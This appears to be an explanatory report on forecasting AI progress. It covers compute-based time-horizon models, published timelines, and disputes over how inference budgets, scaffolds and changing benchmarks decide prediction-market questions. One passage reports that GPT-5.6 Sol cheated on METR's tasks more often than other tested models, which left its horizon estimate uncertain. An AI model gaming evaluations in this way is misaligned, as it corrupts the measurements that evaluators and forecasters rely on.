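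They start with two assumptions. First, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by an algorithmic factor A, which measures how efficiently developers use that compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Second, algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, with β and λ above zero

The exponent β accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. The formula doesn't include researchers' labour, so it rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve AI faster and faster without needing more computing.

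When experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, then

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute. Both the horizon and OpenAI's research and training compute grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant too. With γ constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year, its exponential growth rate halves, and the horizon's doubling time rises from seven months to 14.

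Whitfill and colleagues tested the constant elasticity on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models that differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama horizons on METR's tasks. A single slope for all 30 data points explained about 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and training data. The elasticity was about 0.45, so doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%. The largest models fell slightly below the line, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

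The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumes that spending keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate after that. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than in a simple extrapolation. The delay is longer at 80% because the 80% horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

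Whitfill and colleagues also checked two of their assumptions. When the formula includes researchers' labour, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. There are hints in the largest models that returns to training compute diminish. If they do, the delays get longer, and the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

The calendar dates already look too late. If leading models had a horizon of about one working week in November 2026, and that horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach one working month at 50% reliability in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The formula could still be useful for longer horizons, which would depend more on computing growth after 2028. But if AI is now speeding up AI research, as METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests, the assumption that only computing limits progress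 is less safe than it was in 2025.

Leaving out inference may also bias the result. If larger token budgets caused part of the past growth in horizons, the formula overstates the effect of training and research compute, and a slowdown in training alone would delay progress less than it implies. The proportional rule could still be about right if growth in inference budgets slowed at the same time, which is plausible because training and inference compete for many of the same chips and the same money.

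The seven-year delay applies to the first date, when a model can do the task at all. Any affordability delay comes after that. Slower growth in computing would probably lengthen the affordability delay too, because better algorithms and cheaper hardware make a fixed ability cheaper.

### How do published forecasts treat inference spending?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes its main model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model extends METR's time horizons, but allows for slower growth in computing and staff and for AI speeding up research. Its main coding milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading developer's whole coding staff.

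The definition of that milestone includes a spending limit. Automated Coders must be as productive on their own as the human coders were without AI, while using no more than 5% of the developer's computing power. A reader suggested that an Automated Coder might exist in 2031 but be too expensive to deploy until 2035. One of the model's authors replied that the forecast would then give 2035 as the date, and that the 2031 system would be "a very expensive replication" of those abilities.

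The trend that leads to the milestone has no separate spending term. The same author thought that a large majority of the relevant recent gains had not come from inference scaling, and would otherwise have used a longer doubling time. Accounting for spending through the doubling time is reasonable, but it makes the effect of spending hard for readers to see or change.

Another milestone, an AI that outperforms top experts at almost all mental work, has a much looser limit. The AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, but it only has to be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing. An AI could meet that definition years before there was enough computing for it to take over most remote work.

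In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the group had switched to METR's newer task suite and added new models. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) then added two other ways to estimate the date, because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

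Their preferred method extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at leading AI companies. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date is May 2028. Uplift reflects what companies actually spend on AI for their engineers, so one-off record runs affect it less. But AI companies may be willing to pay much more for inference than other employers.

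The other new method links the leading AI company's revenue to Epoch AI's capability index. Revenue depends on what customers are willing to pay, so it partly reflects affordability. But the forecasters acknowledge that the method omits changes in profit margins and in the share of computing used for inference. If revenue grew because customers bought more tokens for each task, the method would attribute that growth to better models.

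The three forecasters combined the methods, added their own judgement, and arrived at median dates of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. These dates assume that progress goes as fast as technically feasible.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) by November expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their simple models extrapolate AI's research judgement, engineers' reported productivity and the share of research tasks that AI has automated, none of which measures cost. That is less of a problem for a forecast about one rich developer than for one about employment elsewhere.

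*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will build software instead of buying it, extends METR's trend line without a term for inference spending. It finds that the 50% horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year. The paper labels the result an extrapolation rather than a forecast of when customers will switch.

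Malo and colleagues treat cost as a separate question. In their framework, a company should build a tool only if the total cost, including model charges, checking, migration, hosting, maintenance and expected failures, is lower than the cost of buying one. Better agents may make the software cheaper to write, but Malo and colleagues leave open whether they also reduce the costs of checking, maintenance and failures.

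The market evidence fits a gap between the first date and the third. In a survey of organizations, 32% of respondents said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functionality with coding agents. But purchased software rose as a share of US investment over the same period.

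## Why do forecasting questions end in disputes over inference budgets?

Forecasting questions end in disputes when they set a target score without specifying how much can be spent on inference to reach it. The answer to "Will an AI score 30% on this test by December?" can be yes based on a developer's expensive run but no based on an independent tester's cheaper one. Even a question with a spending limit can be hard to settle, because developers often don't publish what a record run cost.

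### How does someone settle a forecasting question?

Every forecasting question has written rules that decide its outcome, called resolution criteria, and a resolver who applies them after the deadline. On Manifold, a prediction market that runs mainly on play money, the person who wrote a question usually resolves it. Traders buy shares in an outcome, and the share price is the market's estimate of that outcome's probability. If the rules don't fit what happened, the resolver can choose "N/A", which cancels the bets.

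A forecasting question that specifies only a score and a date leaves open the budget, the number of attempts, the scaffold and whose test counts. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI said its o3-mini model solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt with a Python tool, but the model solved only 11% with Epoch AI's scaffold. Whether AI had passed 30% therefore depended on whose test counted.

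### FrontierMath and a limit nobody could check

In 2025, AI Digest's yearly survey asked AI forecasters to predict the best FrontierMath score at the end of that year. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* copied the question and its rules. An AI could use any scaffold, but its compute couldn't cost more than paying a person to do the same task equally well. The rules also excluded pass@k, where a grader picks the best of k answers, because mathematicians normally have to give a single answer.

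OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for its o3 preview without saying what the run cost. Eric Neyman, a trader, asked how the question would resolve if it closed at the end of 2024. He guessed 5–10%, based on a lower score in OpenAI's chart. Eli Lifland, who was resolving the question for AI Digest, replied with a rough calculation and then revised it.

| | Cost per problem to score 8% | Cost per problem to score 25% | Score at which o3 costs as much as a person |
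|---|---|---|---|
| Human mathematicians | $200 | $1,000 | |
| o3, first estimate | $20 | $10,000 | 16% |
| o3, revised estimate | $7 | $1,200 | 24% |

*Lifland's rough estimates, from Manifold.*

Lifland assumed that each extra point multiplies the cost by a constant factor. The first estimate relied on a tweet by an Epoch AI employee, which seemed to imply that o3 cost about as much per problem on FrontierMath as on ARC-AGI. Lifland then decided that the tweet probably referred to the cost of the whole test, and also dropped an allowance for FrontierMath's harder problems. These changes moved the estimate from the 10–20% range to the 20–30% range, so the outcome would have depended largely on how Lifland read the tweet.

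When AI passed 30%, Manifold opened a second market of the same name with higher ranges. There, a trader named bens called OpenAI's 32% score meaningless because OpenAI hadn't tested other models under the same conditions. The trader likened this to comparing ordinary exam results with those of a student who had unlimited time, internet access and ten tries. Another trader, Bayesian, replied that picking the best of ten tries with the answer key would be malpractice, but letting an AI reason for longer without seeing the answers was legitimate.

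The rules supported Bayesian on scaffolds, but neither trader knew whether OpenAI's run had cost less than human work. AI Digest would make the final decision, and Bayesian thought Manifold might have to reverse the first market's outcome if AI Digest rejected the 32%. Later results made the argument irrelevant, and AI Digest settled the question at 40.7%, just above the median forecast of 40% from its 421 respondents, according to Epoch AI.

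The creator of the Manifold question *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark* (SOTA means state of the art) faced the same choice between Epoch AI's test and the highest reported score. If the two differed, the creator planned to ask an uninvolved person to guess which model was best. The question resolved in favour of an OpenAI GPT model.

The cost rule was easier to apply to RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems for which METR had compared the cost of agents with that of people. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* accepted a score that Claude had reached with the best of 128 half-hour attempts, because these attempts together cost less than the human work. But the survey excluded best-of-k scores on another benchmark.

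### ARC-AGI and the fine print

Manifold's market *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* limited spending to roughly the $10,000 that ARC Prize allowed on its public leaderboard. The creator warned that it was unclear how to treat private models with no known price. In December 2024, the o3 preview passed 85% only in its high-compute configuration, which cost far more than the limit, while the cheaper configuration scored 83% on the public tasks. The option for January 1, 2025 resolved No, and one trader regretted "trading too fast before reading the fine print".

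A token limit caused a different problem in Manifold's *Before 2028, will any AI model achieve the same or greater benchmarks*, which asked whether a model could match the o3 preview's scores with at most 1 million reasoning tokens per question. The description said that o3 had used 5.7 billion tokens per task on ARC-AGI, but the creator later realized that this number covered 1,024 separate attempts. It also appears to be the total for 100 tasks. If so, o3 used only about 56,000 tokens per attempt, far below the question's limit.

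The creator considered N/A but resolved the question Yes, because anything else would have felt unfair to people who held Yes shares. A commenter also noted that the released o3 had scored slightly worse on some benchmarks than the preview, so arguably no model had yet met the conditions. The rules didn't specify whether "per question" included all the samples, or who had to measure the tokens.

Traders can also misunderstand which competition a question covers. In the comments on a question about a 50% score on ARC-AGI-2, Manifold traders worked out that the question probably counted only open-source entries that used at most $50 of computing. In that case, a leading company's model could pass 50% without affecting the outcome.

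Manifold traders discussed whether custom scaffolds should count in a question about which company would first pass 50% on ARC-AGI-3. One had seen a fairly simple scaffold bring Claude Opus 4.6 to about 80% on the public games, when official scores were still in the low single digits. Another suggested relying entirely on ARC Prize's leaderboard. The public games may be easier than the hidden ones, but the gap between the scores is large enough that the question needed a rule about scaffolds.

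### Several answers to one Olympiad

In July 2025, an AI from Google DeepMind (2025) scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's coordinators graded the solutions. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* resolved Yes for mathematics, but its *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved No because it required a model that some people outside the developer could already use.

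Polymarket, which uses real money, had a question on whether any AI would win gold in 2025, and it could be read in two ways. People traded about $1 million on it, according to Struct, a site that lists Polymarket trades. Google's result seems to meet the condition, but the rules named two prize organisations, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, as the source for the outcome. In the last listed trades, a Yes share cost a tenth of a cent, so traders were almost certain the question would resolve No.

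Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* gave the AI the same time limits as human contestants, but a time limit doesn't cap spending, because a developer can run many copies of a model at once. A question meant to compare an AI with a student at similar cost would also need to limit compute.

### When the test changes before the deadline

A question can also become ambiguous after people have started betting on it. Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* relied on ARC Prize's verified leaderboard. ARC Prize then made the scoring slightly more generous, partly by comparing AI with the median human player instead of the second-best. The question's creator would have preferred the original rules, but ARC Prize didn't publish the data needed to apply them. The change added only about half a point, so it was unlikely to affect the outcome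 unless a model scored very close to 50%.

METR's time horizons have changed much more. When METR (2026) switched to its new task suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. In March it corrected an error in its curve fitting, and from May it considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable. METR also doesn't promise to test every important model, and its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

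GPT-5.6 Sol posed a different problem in June because it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR (2026) gave three estimates and considered none of them robust.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
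| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

*Figures from METR.*

Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* asks for the longest horizon "as measured by METR" and lists 18 thresholds from 6 to 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass three by the first estimate and all 18 by the second. The question doesn't mention cheating, the token budget, the task suite or what happens if METR has no reliable number. METR's usual rule supports 11.3 hours, but the resolver would still have to decide whether to count an estimate that METR doesn't trust.

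People at METR had expected this kind of trouble. In an informal poll that a trader posted on the same page, with about a dozen respondents, they gave an average chance of only about 60% that a question about the year-end horizon would resolve unambiguously.

Other question writers planned for some of these problems. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* covered models released by the end of February but used the results METR had published by April 30, which allowed two months for testing. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* used METR's "headline" result and might resolve N/A if METR switched to very different tasks. But Manifold's *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time* left out a basic detail, and a trader had to ask whether it meant 50% or 80% horizons.

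The most detailed rules are in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, which comes from AI Digest's 2026 survey. They cover how to calculate the human cost that limits an AI's spending, as well as pass@k, contaminated training data, late testing and new task suites. They also name Lifland as the final judge.

Suppose an AI solves four of ten tasks, and the four cheapest of the ten would cost $100, $200, $300 and $400 if people did them. Those four add up to $1,000. Each of the six unsolved tasks counts as $400, the highest cost among the four, so the AI may spend $3,400 in total. If it solves a fifth task and the fifth-cheapest costs $1,000, the limit rises to $7,000. An AI that was over budget with four solved tasks could therefore be within budget with five.

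This limit probably matters little for METR's tasks, because successful runs usually cost a small fraction of human wages. The clause on new task suites is more likely to cause disagreement. Under it, a new suite counts only if it is a clear successor, with comparable difficulty at the same task length. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, so Lifland may have to decide whether the new suite meets that condition.

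### Cotra's forecast for 2026

A changing test also makes forecasts harder to score when no money is involved. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon at the end of 2026, with a 60% chance of a horizon between about 15 hours (the 20th percentile) and about 40 hours (the 80th).

METR's later estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end was close to the previous record of about five hours, and the high end was well above Cotra's 80th percentile. The measurement alone therefore couldn't show whether AI had hardly improved or had already passed the year-end forecast.

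In March, Cotra judged the forecast much too low, partly because of evidence from outside METR's suite. Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than most people expected. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, "if we could measure this".

Cotra also doubted that a time horizon would still be useful for projects that take several weeks. A team can split such a project into parts, so a group of agents might finish it even if no single agent could. A colleague suggested measuring how long a human team would need instead. But if groups of agents count, the outcome depends on how many agents the tester pays for, so the forecasting question needs a limit on their combined spending.

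News reports on METR's November update put the best models at about a working week, or 40 hours. That is well above Cotra's January median but less than half of the March guess. The estimate comes from a different set of tasks, so it is only a rough test of either forecast.

### A model question

Suppose a benchmark called BuildTest contains 100 software projects. A badly worded question would be:

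> Will an AI score 80% on BuildTest by the end of 2027?

A better version asks:

> Will an AI model released to the public by December 31, 2027 complete at least 80 of the 100 tasks in BuildTest 2.0 under the rules below?

| Detail | Rule |
|---|---|
| Cost cap | The full run costs at most $5,000, including failed tasks, discarded drafts and any extra agents. |
| Currency and prices | The cap is in US dollars, without adjustment for inflation. The resolver uses the developer's public prices on the model's release date, including standard caching discounts but not promotions. |
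| Attempts | The agent submits one answer per task. It may write many drafts and run its own tests, but it can't see the hidden tests or their results. |
| Scaffold | The evaluator may use any scaffold that was public by the deadline, but must use the same one for every task. |
| Evaluator | BuildTest's maintainers run the test. A developer's own result counts only if the maintainers reproduce it under these rules. |
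| Benchmark version | Only version 2.0 counts. The maintainers may correct grading errors but may not replace tasks. |
| Cheating | A task counts as failed if the agent exploited a flaw in the grading. |
| Late results | Results count if the maintainers publish them by March 31, 2028. |
| Fallback | If the maintainers publish no qualifying test, a named judge uses the best independent test that follows the other rules. If there is none, the question resolves N/A. |

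*An invented benchmark and question.*

Suppose a developer announces a score of 88 from a run that cost $90,000, and the maintainers then test the same model within the cap and get 76. Traders could argue for either answer to the first version of the question. If no other model does better, the second version resolves No.

### The price of precision

A precise question can resolve in a way that misses what people wanted to know. If a model completed 80 BuildTest tasks for $5,100, the question would resolve No because the model had slightly exceeded the spending cap. Asking for the highest score within the cap avoids part of this problem, because a score of 79 is then recorded as 79 rather than as a No. A model could still narrowly exceed the cap, so it helps to ask the same question at two or three budgets.

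The greater danger is that nobody runs the required test. Suppose there is a 70% chance that some model could pass and, independently, a 50% chance that anyone will test it under the stated rules. If an untested model counts as No, the probability of Yes is 35%, and readers may mistake doubts about testing for doubts about AI capability. If the question resolves N/A without a test, the market can stay near 70%, but half the time nobody will learn whether the forecast was right.

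AI Digest's 2025 survey had problems of both kinds. One question, on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, resolved N/A because OpenAI removed the category. The RE-Bench question resolved at 1.13, close to the median forecast of 1.1, but that score came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them.

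A narrow question can still be resolved if its rules let the creator use judgement. Manifold's *What will be o3's score on FrontierMath?* was supposed to be resolved using OpenAI's own figure for the released model, but OpenAI didn't publish one, and the rules allowed the creator to use judgement after two weeks. Epoch AI had measured 10%. Although its scores tended to be lower than OpenAI's, the creator reasoned that o3 had probably not improved much since the preview's 25.2%, and resolved the question as "less than 30%". This was easy partly because the lowest range was so wide. A choice between 10–20% and 20–30% would have been much harder to defend.

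Question writers can also make a result more likely by adopting conditions that an evaluator already uses. If BuildTest's maintainers always spend $20,000, a $5,000 cap is of little use unless the maintainers also record the score at each level of spending.
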